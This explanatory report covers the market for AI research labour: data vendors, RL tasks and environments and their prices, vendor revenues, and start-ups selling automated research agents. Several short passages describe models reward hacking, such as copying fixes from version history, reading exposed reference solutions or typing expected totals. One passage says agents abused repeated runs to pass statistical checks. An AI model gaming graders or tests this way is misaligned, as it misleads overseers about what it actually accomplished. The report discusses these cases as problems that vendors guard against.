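# Selling automated AI research and development: the market, its effect on the pace of AI, and its governance

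## What AI research labour is and who sells it

AI research labour is the work of making AI models better. It covers preparing data, writing training tasks, engineering, running experiments and evaluating results, and people or AI systems can do it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their staff do much of this work, and they buy the rest. They have long bought labelled data, and they now also buy simulated workplaces in which models practise. Since 2025, a few start-ups have offered research carried out by AI agents.

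AI research labour is more varied than the word "research" suggests. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including watching a training run for faults and keeping a large cluster of chips working. The paper rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 2, the AI assists while a human leads; at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request under human supervision; at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The paper acknowledges that these scores are subjective. The list of tasks may be more useful than the scores, since a buyer can use it to check which tasks a product for "automated AI research" covers.

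### How developers build a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, to give it a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI. Post-training then refines the model for use, and takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour.

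Post-training has several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. In learning from human preferences, people choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

Inference is the use of a model after training, for example when someone asks it to plan a trip. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or code editor, and with software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

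### One improvement, from weakness to release

A developer's own researchers decide which of its model's weaknesses to work on, based on test scores and how customers use the product. They might choose, for example, to improve how the model builds pivot tables, the spreadsheet summaries that group figures by region or by month. Developers can buy help with the tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience help write GDPval, a set of more than 1,000 work tasks from 44 occupations. But a developer's priorities are sensitive, and a vendor that receives an order for spreadsheet tasks learns what its customer is working on. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI, give confidentiality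 as one reason developers keep some of the work in-house.

Next the developer gathers data. It can use public files, records of customers' sessions, synthetic data (examples that another model generates) and data from people. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes the fairly standard form of human labelling, or annotation, in which a small group of researchers defines a task and a labelling scheme, and workers apply the scheme to the data. For pivot tables, workers might write sample solutions with explanations, mark the errors in the model's attempts, or pick the better of two results. Developers can buy all of this. The sellers range from platforms that give small jobs to workers at home to firms that place accountants, doctors or lawyers on contracts of three months or longer.

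RL requires exercises as well as examples, and each exercise consists of an environment, a task and a grader. The environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of Excel that the model can operate. The task is an instruction to achieve something in it, such as turning a raw dataset into a table of revenue by region. The grader is a program or model that scores the attempt, for example by comparing the result with a reference solution. Software engineers build the environment, and specialists in the field write the tasks, expected solutions and scoring rules. One copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 start-ups that sell such environments. Data vendors, the older companies that supply developers with human-made labels and expert answers, also sell them.

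Good tasks are hard to write. Common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Their chief worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program may copy the fix from the program's later version history.

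For programming tasks, software already does part of this work. Kourabi and Patel say the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, probably resembles what developers do in private. It starts with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A language model writes installation instructions for each candidate. The pipeline then keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. That leaves 21,336 tasks. Spreadsheet work seldom comes with ready-made tests, which is one reason to expect people still write more of those tasks by hand.

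The training code also has to change so that it uses a different mix of data, scores attempts in a new way and connects to the copy of Excel. Staff engineers do this, increasingly with coding agents. According to the trade magazine R&D World, OpenAI has said its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, to debug training runs and manage deployment. An outside seller can offer the same engineering, either as a contractor's hours or as an agent's output.

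Before committing to the change, the developer tests it on a small scale. Frontier developers disclose little about this step, so the best evidence on it comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain that they tested ideas on small models to make decisions about the large one. However, a small model may do no better than chance on a hard test, and the gap between two versions may be noise. The team therefore pooled scores over groups of related tests, devised substitute measures on which small models do show differences, and either enlarged the noisiest tests or dropped them.

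These trials consume experiment compute, the computing power used to try out ideas rather than to train or serve the final model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours for Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data generation, and found that 82.2% went to experiments, failed runs and other development. The share was 68.5% in pre-training and over 91% in every later stage, and a developer would normally fix something as specific as pivot tables in those later stages.

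Commercial developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The margins of error are wide, and the remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. Still, the three companies and the non-profit differ greatly in size, and all of them spent most of their R&D compute on something other than the models they released.

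The final run comes next and uses training compute. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training and the stages closest to it took about 47 of those days, and post-training about nine. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the search for the training recipe, which the team had largely settled beforehand. Engineers watch for faults during the run and restart the job after crashes. A developer without its own chips rents them from a cloud provider.

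RL blurs the line between training and inference, because the model has to produce attempts before it can be trained on them. In Olmo 3's reasoning models, an attempt averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts. More engineers could not simply have removed that wait, because the team had already put considerable effort into reducing it, as Morrison and colleagues note. Generating attempts still took about eight times as long as the training step.

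Last, the developer evaluates the new version on tests kept out of the training data, checks that nothing else got worse, and releases it. Outsiders do some of this work too. *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of how developers set values and collect data, quotes Anthropic's statement that workers from several data platforms select preferred outputs, evaluate answers and probe its models for safety flaws. After release, the developer can find the next weakness from customers' complaints and usage records.

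Developers use inference compute both to serve those customers and to run AI agents internally, so it is also an input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, which could still be modest if it started very small. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any developer spends in this way.

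### Three kinds of product

Sellers in this market offer people's time and judgement, finished artefacts, and research or engineering done by AI agents. These products differ in what the buyer ends up with.

A developer that buys workers' time gets a lawyer or a programmer for some weeks and has to direct and check the work. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that the main value of the large data vendors is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than the developer could hire.

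Artefacts are datasets, tasks, graders and environments. The buyer can reuse them. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites as one-time purchases and keeps them for later models. The seller can also sell copies to other customers unless the contract forbids it. Human time goes into every artefact, and the same vendor often sells both.

With an agent, the buyer pays for experiments run or for a model that performs better. Autoscience, a Californian start-up, describes a managed service of hundreds of automated research scientists that continuously generate and ship improvements to customers' models. Jarmin's *You can now hire 24/7 Machine Learning Engineer employees* advertises an autonomous engineer to which a company assigns projects. Both descriptions come from the sellers. The customers Autoscience names are Fortune 500 and large private companies that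 train specialised models, not frontier developers.

Companies that advertise products for AI research probably make up the smaller part of this market. Customers can use a general coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, to fix either a payroll system or a training script, and they pay for both in the same way. Much of the AI research done by agents is therefore sold through products that are not labelled as AI research, and the biggest sellers are frontier developers. Sales figures for specialised research agents would leave out nearly all of these indirect sales.

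### From crowd labelling to research agents

The trade began with small, cheap tasks. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how technology companies in richer countries sent labelling to workers elsewhere through microtask platforms such as Appen, ClickWorker and Microworkers, where most workers count as independent contractors. Scale AI, for years one of the largest suppliers, dates from this period and was in the start-up investor Y Combinator's summer 2016 intake (Y Combinator, 2026). For work published in 2022, Anthropic's researchers hired people to judge a language model's answers, first through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later through the freelance site Upwork, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). Demand then moved to experts, and firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake grew by supplying them. These firms gained further in 2025, when Meta absorbed most of Scale AI and other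 developers largely stopped using Scale so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, set off the demand for tasks and environments. Research agents came last. Autoscience's first agent had papers accepted at academic workshops in 2025, and the company released a commercial product in 2026.

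### The questions in dispute

People who follow this market disagree about whether agents can do AI R&D. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) found that researchers expected coding and debugging to be automated first, but differed widely on when the rest would follow. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and the disagreement has shifted towards the parts of the work that are hard to score, such as choosing which experiments to run.

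Even a capable agent may not speed up AI progress much. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data as separate inputs to progress, and a shortage of any one can hold back the others. If a developer's chips are already running experiments around the clock, another hundred researchers, human or artificial, will mostly add to the queue for compute. But if those experiments are badly chosen or badly written, better labour could get more out of the same chips. How readily labour can substitute for compute remains an open empirical question.

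Outside vendors might only save leading developers some time, since these developers have money and staff and, according to Barber and Denain's sources, are building more environments themselves. But vendors also sell to companies behind the frontier. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve their models, though they provide no sales records. If they are right, outside vendors mainly help other companies keep closer to the leaders, and have less effect on how fast the leaders move.

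Finally, it is unclear who is responsible for the results. A company that builds an environment often cannot tell how its customer uses it, as one founder told Barber and Denain. The customer seldom has to disclose how much of its research is now done by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post introducing a paper, reports that there is little data on how such automation affects oversight. It proposes 14 measures that would help, including staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. Most of these measures depend on information that only the developers hold.

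## The trade in human expertise and training tasks

A developer that wants its model to handle spreadsheets better might order 1,000 training tasks from a data vendor. Vendors keep most contracts private and differ in their procedures, but Barber and Denain, and Kourabi and Patel, describe enough of the work to show how a typical order proceeds.

### From order to training

The developer first writes a specification that sets out the software and type of work, the number of tasks, how hard they should be for a given model, and the delivery format. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most domains. A sandbox is an isolated software environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems, and a common framework saves the developer from adapting each vendor's product separately.

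The vendor then recruits experts, in this case accountants and financial analysts. Many large vendors started as hiring or job-matching companies, so they already had ways to find and screen people. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at instructing models matter more for this work than training in machine learning.

The experts write the tasks, solutions and scoring rules. A short program can check a table of revenue by region, but a written commentary on the same figures needs a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Engineers build the copy of the spreadsheet program. Many copies are poor. A researcher at one AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that vendors had used AI to generate buggy websites that were useless for training.

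In the next step, the blind solve, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the reference solution. If both experts reach the same result, the instruction is probably clear and the task possible. If their results differ, the instruction may omit something, such as whether revenue includes tax, or the reference solution may be wrong. Blind solves are most useful for tasks that the model never passes, because the vendor cannot otherwise tell whether the task is hard or impossible.

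The vendor also has to check for reward hacking. Staff can let a model attempt the task many times and read the attempts that scored well. A model might find the reference solution in a folder the engineers forgot to close off, or type the expected total into a cell without building the table. Staff then fix the grader and run the model again. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that graders rarely work on the first try, and one founder spoke of "many many iterations".

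The vendor measures how often a model passes each task, drops or rewrites those that are too easy or too hard, and delivers the final set. It often delivers the tasks in containers, packages that hold a program with all its settings, so that the developer can run many copies at once. Kourabi and Patel report that the developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 at the same time.

Developers then use most tasks for RL. An employee of one environment start-up estimated that requests for RL tasks outnumbered requests for benchmarks, which test finished models, by 10 or 20 to one. A developer can also save the model's successful attempts and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. One founder thought that developers behind the frontier preferred this because a large RL system is hard to build and examples are easy to add to a training mix.

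### Why the pass rate matters

A model learns nothing from a task with a pass rate of 0% or 100%. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, the learning signal for each attempt depends on how its reward differs from the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, that difference is zero.

In a simplified version, the grader scores each success 1 and each failure 0, and the method subtracts the group's average from each score. If the model makes 64 attempts and two succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success gets +0.97 and each failure gets −0.03. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the two successes and slightly less likely to repeat what it did in the failures.

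If all 64 attempts fail, the average is 0 and every attempt gets 0 − 0 = 0. If all 64 succeed, the average is 1 and every attempt gets 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases the method reinforces nothing, so the developer has paid for 64 attempts that leave the model unchanged.

This explains why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, it has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 128. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance in 64 attempts falls to about 6%. More attempts raise the chance of a success but use more computing power.

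The right difficulty also changes during training. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because a model that has learned from the easier tasks may begin to pass the ones it had always failed. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the developer might discard the task. Vendors therefore cannot sell the same set of tasks indefinitely, at least to customers whose models keep improving.

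The rule has exceptions. A task with a 0% pass rate is useless for the simple form of RL, but a rubric that gives partial credit can still separate better failures from worse ones. An expert's solution to the task may also be worth buying, because a model can learn from a single good solution in supervised fine-tuning.

### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain gathered most of the prices below in early 2026. The figure for a simple website comes from Kourabi and Patel.

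| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to about $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one vendor | often six to seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

These figures are recollections from a few people, and no buyer or seller has released financial records to confirm them. The range for a single task is the best supported, since several interviewees agreed on it. The $300,000 figure comes from one person.

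The price depends partly on the field. Mathematics tasks are cheap to produce because they need no simulated software, but interviewees thought demand for them might be shrinking. Coding remains the largest market, and Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to turn the start-ups' private code into environments. Interviewees expected the market for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, to grow fastest.

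Exclusivity costs so much because the vendor gives up its other sales. An exclusive sale at 4 to 5 times the usual price earns as much as four or five non-exclusive sales, and most environment start-ups have only one to three customers. A larger vendor can earn high margins by selling the same data repeatedly. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports a gross margin of 80–90% on the ready-made data that Micro1, a Californian vendor, can sell to several customers. Exclusive rights keep a developer's rivals from training on the same tasks, at least until another vendor makes similar ones.

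### A worked order

Developers pay for the computing power to train on a task as well as for the task itself. Mechanize, a start-up that sells software engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during RL. It assumes that the model makes 64 attempts at a task, repeated five times during training, for a total of 320 attempts. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50.

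At these prices, a hypothetical order of 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost the developer $1.0m. Training on them at $2,400 a task would cost another $2.4m, for a total of $3.4m. If a fifth of the tasks were faulty, the developer would have wasted $0.2m on the tasks and $0.48m on computing power.

The developer is then left with 800 good tasks, at a cost of $4,250 each. For the same total, it could have bought and trained on 800 faultless tasks priced at $1,850 each. It would therefore gain by paying up to 85% more per task for faultless ones.

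In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published on Mechanize's website, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for spending a fixed budget on a few hand-made tasks that give the model precise feedback, rather than on many cheap generated ones that are less varied and less informative. Their company, Mechanize, sells hand-made tasks.

The strength of the argument depends on the cost of computing power, which others estimate to be much lower. On the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the commenter jsd suggested $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. The two estimates assume similar numbers of attempts, but jsd put each attempt at $0.10 to $1. At those prices, the most a developer should pay for a faultless task in the example falls from $1,850 to between about $1,250 and $1,500, so quality would still be worth a premium, but a much smaller one.

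The example also counts every faulty task only as wasted money. A task that no attempt can pass is fairly harmless, since the developer can notice the failures early and remove it. But a task that rewards cheating may do more damage than the wasted money, because the model learns to cheat while its scores look good.

Developers have an incentive to automate this work. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $1,000 each, these would have cost nearly $25m. SWE-smith, a public project, makes tasks by inserting errors into working programs, for instance by having a model rewrite a function with a subtle mistake or by deleting a loop. It keeps only the errors that cause at least one existing test to fail. Such methods work best where software can check the result, so vendors still employ lawyers and accountants.

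Quality control is the main limit on the supply of hand-made tasks. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may hand the task to a language model and submit its answer as their own. One founder said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard limited the company's revenue. This suggests that a developer cannot quickly get twice as many good tasks just by doubling its budget.

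### Reading the vendors' revenue figures

Most revenue figures that data vendors announce are gross, meaning they include everything customers pay. A vendor that bills a developer $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time, and pays the lawyer $65, has gross revenue of $100 and net revenue of $35. Many of the figures are also run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year.

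Mercor, which supplies experts such as lawyers, doctors and engineers, shows how much these distinctions matter. In November 2026, its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed more than 100 customers and a gross run rate of $3bn, as NDTV reported. The run rate is the latest month's sales of $250m multiplied by twelve. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614m in the first half of 2026, based on the company's financial documents. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360m for that year. Yet Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor ended 2025 with a run rate of $760m, more than twice its gross revenue for the year.

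Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. On a gross run rate of $3bn, Mercor would keep $0.9bn to $1.2bn a year before paying its own staff and other costs. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026), summarising The Information's reporting, gives a gross margin of 33% for the second quarter of 2026, within the 30–40% that such payments would leave. The margin for 2025 was about 27%.

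Gross revenue is the better guide to what developers spend on human expertise because it includes everything they pay, while net revenue better reflects the size of the vendor's own business.

### The main sellers

Mercor is the largest of these vendors by published run rate. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that the company had raised $750m at a valuation of $20bn, double its October 2025 valuation. Riley (2026) pointed out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company has not disclosed how much of this was new capital and how much went to employees selling their shares.

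About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, so the claim of more than 100 customers makes its revenue look more widely spread than it is. In fundraising material, Mercor forecasts that this share will fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to banks and other ordinary companies, according to Zhidongxi.

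In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. The purchase moves Mercor further from selling experts' time towards selling environments. Foody had earlier invested his own money in Deeptune, and Dina (2026) raised the question of a conflict of interest in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

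Surge is older and specialises in expert judgements of models' answers. Kourabi and Patel put its run rate at close to $1bn in January 2026, and Forbes estimates its value at about $24bn. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its gross run rate from AI training had reached nearly $1bn, up from $550m in January 2026 and no more than $10m a year before. Turing, another established data vendor, has moved into environments, mainly copies of websites and applications.

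The environment start-ups are far smaller, and Kourabi and Patel report that most have fewer than 20 employees. Mechanize describes its products as practical simulations of real work and hopes they will help automate ordinary jobs. Prime Intellect gives its environments away and runs a public exchange, the Environments Hub, where others can share theirs. It has paid outside programmers bounties to build some of its environments, including AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible. A developer with little money can use these public tasks, but they give it no advantage over anyone else.

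Other vendors sell finished data instead of people's time. Snorkel AI charges for datasets and environments, and uses AI for much of the checking. Its chief executive told Reuters in September 2026 that its run rate had passed $350m, up from roughly $20m a year earlier (*Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). In China, a rival to Surge reached a valuation of $1bn on $30m of orders, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

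### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI led this market until June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3bn for a 49% stake in the company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new AI unit at Meta and took some staff with him. Other developers then had to consider whether their orders from Scale would help a direct competitor.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200m with Scale in 2025 but decided to leave, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Verdict's *Google to terminate Scale AI partnership* relayed that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also considering leaving. OpenAI's finance chief at first signalled that the company would stay, but Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) soon reported that it was phasing out its work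 with Scale.

OpenAI denied that Meta was the reason. According to the Macedonian news site Denar.mk, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had been winding down its work with Scale for six to twelve months and wanted vendors better suited to its newest models. Scale said that Meta would have no voting rights and no access to customers' data, but Wang and his colleagues already knew about the orders placed by Meta's rivals.

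The departures helped Scale's competitors. Handshake said demand from leading AI developers had tripled overnight, and the chief executive of Labelbox, another vendor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue, according to the newsletter ARPU, which cited their statements to Reuters. Both companies had reason to advertise their gains. Handshake's later revenue makes its claim believable, although demand was growing across the market anyway.

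Scale's losses are hard to measure because estimates of its 2024 revenue differ. Reuters reported $870m, of which Google paid $150m, or about 17%, while Kourabi and Patel put the total above $1.4bn. Scale cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal, and in 2026 it dismissed dozens more from the team that serves frontier developers. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that Forbes still projects revenue of more than $1bn for 2026, helped by contracts with governments and large companies. In a July press release, Scale AI (2026) stated that its data still supports model development at many of the major frontier labs, but did not name them. Kourabi and Patel, however, found that Scale no longer serves the leading developers as it once did.

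Mercor had a similar but smaller crisis. Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely after a security breach in late March 2026 put Mercor's customers and contractors at risk. Mercor called the effect on their data "very limited", and OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor's run rate kept rising, so losing one large buyer hurt it far less than losing several at once hurt Scale.

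### Why developers bring work in-house

The trouble at Scale gave developers another reason to do more of the work themselves. They could also save part of the vendor's margin. If a developer spends $200m with a vendor whose margin is a third, the vendor keeps about $67m. With an in-house team, though, the developer would have to pay for its own recruiters and quality control.

Some of the work also suits insiders better. A frontier developer's own researchers know more about AI research than most contractors, so they are well placed to write tasks in that field. Google owns the spreadsheet and email programs that other developers have to imitate, and can see how people use them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build tasks from its customers' sessions. Other developers work with the companies that own the software. Anthropic, for example, has worked with Benchling, which makes software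 for biologists.

Developers obtain human data in different ways. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and passes contractors' work through an internal platform called Feather. xAI has hired its own tutors since it began. Anthropic has instead become the first customer of dozens of new companies, often on exclusive contracts. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers so that they compete on price. Managing so many small companies takes effort, however.

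So far, in-house work has not shrunk the outside trade. Barber and Denain heard of substantially more work moving in-house around the start of 2026, but Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate almost quadrupled between the end of 2025 and October 2026. Vendors can hire a large group of specialists for a few months and then let them go, which is harder for a developer with permanent staff.

### Total spending

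Public figures on buyers' spending are scarce and dated. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1bn on RL environments over the following year. The company has not confirmed what it spent.

The latest revenue figures for Mercor, Handshake, Surge, Micro1 and Snorkel add up to nearly $6bn a year, which gives a rough idea of the market's size. That sum includes Micro1's gross run rate, which Inc. Russia put at $500m. Scale's projected revenue would bring the total to about $7bn. This total mixes run rates from different months of 2026 with a projection for the year, and some of the money comes from governments and ordinary companies. It also leaves out Turing, the environment start-ups and the developers' own teams.

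Computing power costs much more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend around $19bn on computing power for research and development in 2026, almost three times the combined revenue of these six vendors. A developer that large could pay considerably more for reliable tasks without raising its total costs much, if vendors could find enough people to write and check them.

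## Companies that sell automated AI research

Data vendors supply training material and leave the research to the developer, but a newer group of companies sells the research itself, or plans to. Their products are research agents, AI systems that propose changes to a model or its code, run the experiments and act on the results. Four of these companies, Autoscience, Recursive Superintelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, had together announced about $3.1bn in funding by early December 2026. None of the four appears to have reported any revenue.

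### How a research agent works

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small-scale example of this work. Competitors alter the code that trains a small language model so that the model learns faster. In one version, they try to reduce the number of training steps, or small adjustments to the model, needed to bring its prediction error (its loss) down to 3.28. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 runs in which agents built on 18 different models attempted this version. Each agent started with code that needed 3,290 steps. The lowest count claimed for a human entry is 2,600.

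The agent first reads the code, along with research papers if it has access to them. In NVIDIA's tutorial *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, the coding agent Codex read a paper about an RL algorithm, planned how to implement it, wrote the code and tests, and began a ten-hour training run to check the result. Prime Intellect cut its agents off from the internet after earlier trials in which agents struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on other people's published attempts.

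Next the agent proposes a change. It might keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, high for longer before lowering it. It edits the code and trains the model for a short time to test the change. A mistake here can make a good idea look bad. An agent built on xAI's Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful change because of errors in its own code.

The agent then scores the change by comparing its loss with that of the unchanged code. Two runs of the same code give slightly different losses, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after a single run, while stronger ones tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when the result seemed worth the extra runs.

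If the change helps, the agent keeps it and builds on the new version. Otherwise it discards the change. The stronger agents retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed, because something that did nothing before might now help. They also removed old improvements that had stopped helping.

In autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, each experiment takes five minutes on one chip. One chip can run 100 experiments in a little over eight hours, while 100 chips can run them in five minutes. Running them all at once saves time, but then no experiment can build on another's results. A seller with many chips can compromise by running many agents in parallel and having each run a long series of experiments.

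At NVIDIA, researchers still set the goals, review progress and make the final decision. Staff also gave Codex written guidance, because an agent may lack details such as where a team stores its files or which score counts.

### Picking the best of 100 runs

Autoscience's chief executive, Eliot Cowan, told R&D World that his company finds it "incredibly useful" to set 100 systems to work independently on the same goal and take the best result. If each run has a 3% chance of finding a real improvement, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The customer therefore has about a 95% chance of getting at least one improvement, and would get three on average.

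But the seller has to work out which three they are. If all 100 runs were useless and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.) With a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, that run would look like an improvement of one percentage point. Luck alone gives a single run such a high score less than 1% of the time, so the score would be good evidence if the seller had done only one run, but it is no evidence when it is the best of 100.

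Retesting on new data solves most of this problem. Suppose three of the 100 runs contain a real improvement of one point, and the seller accepts any run that scores at least 0.66 points above the baseline. About 5% of the useless runs will pass by luck, along with about 80% of the real improvements. The seller then retests the runs that passed, using new data and the same threshold.

| Stage | Useless runs remaining | Real improvements remaining |
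|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 97 | 3 |
| After one test | about 5 | about 2.4 |
| After a fresh test | about 0.2 | about 1.9 |

Most of the apparent improvements that pass one test are false. About nine in ten of those that also pass the fresh test are real, although the seller has lost one real improvement by then.

The fresh test needs new questions as well as new training runs. Retraining with other seeds removes the luck that came from the seed, but an agent that has tried 100 changes against the same questions may have found one that happens to suit them, and that change will do well on those questions every time.

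Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the code passed on the average of eight runs, with seeds that the agent could not change. The average loss had to reach 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which cut the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand. The company added such rules after agents in earlier trials abused the number of runs to pass the statistical test.

The 95% figure also holds only if the runs are independent. Agents built on the same model tend to have the same ideas, and Prime Intellect found that even agents built on different models came up with similar ones. None of them produced a fundamentally new method. If 100 runs amount to only 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one real improvement falls from 95% to 46%. It is therefore more useful for buyers to know how varied the experiments are than how many agents run them.

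### Autoscience

Autoscience raised $14m in March 2026, in a round led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. Its two main systems are Carl, which generates research ideas and writes papers about them, and Mira, the commercial product, which implements ideas in customers' working models. Its managed service targets finance, manufacturing and fraud detection first. The company has not published a price or named a customer.

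Autoscience's evidence is mainly Carl's peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and a silver medal in a Kaggle data science competition against 3,300 teams. The company calls both firsts for an autonomous system. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the main conference, so the paper shows that Carl can produce competent research, but not that the research is useful to a bank. The medal is stronger evidence because Kaggle scored every team in the same way, and silver in a competition of that size means finishing in about the top 5%. But the competition was one of Kaggle's Santa competitions, which set optimisation puzzles, and solving them is quite different from improving a model that a company already uses.

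Results from customers would be more informative. Fraud detection suits this kind of research fairly well, because a bank can test a new model on next month's payments, which no agent has seen. Cowan told R&D World that some companies take months, or more than a year, to adopt new research, and that the delay could make a "six- or seven-figure" difference to their profits that year. If he is right, each of these companies would pay at most a few million dollars a year, so Autoscience would need many such customers to match the main data vendors in size.

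### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence raised $650m in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65bn, according to *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), an overview of companies that try to automate AI research. GV, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, wrote in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the company first wants to train a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" and apply it to AI research. Recursive does not appear to have announced a product, a price or a customer.

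It has, however, released results that outsiders can check. Recursive's June post, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), covers three tests. The score in the first row below is the model's error in bits per byte, so lower is better. The score in the last row shows how close a set of 235 kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a chip, comes to an estimated maximum speed of 1.0.

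| Test | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small model for five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 |

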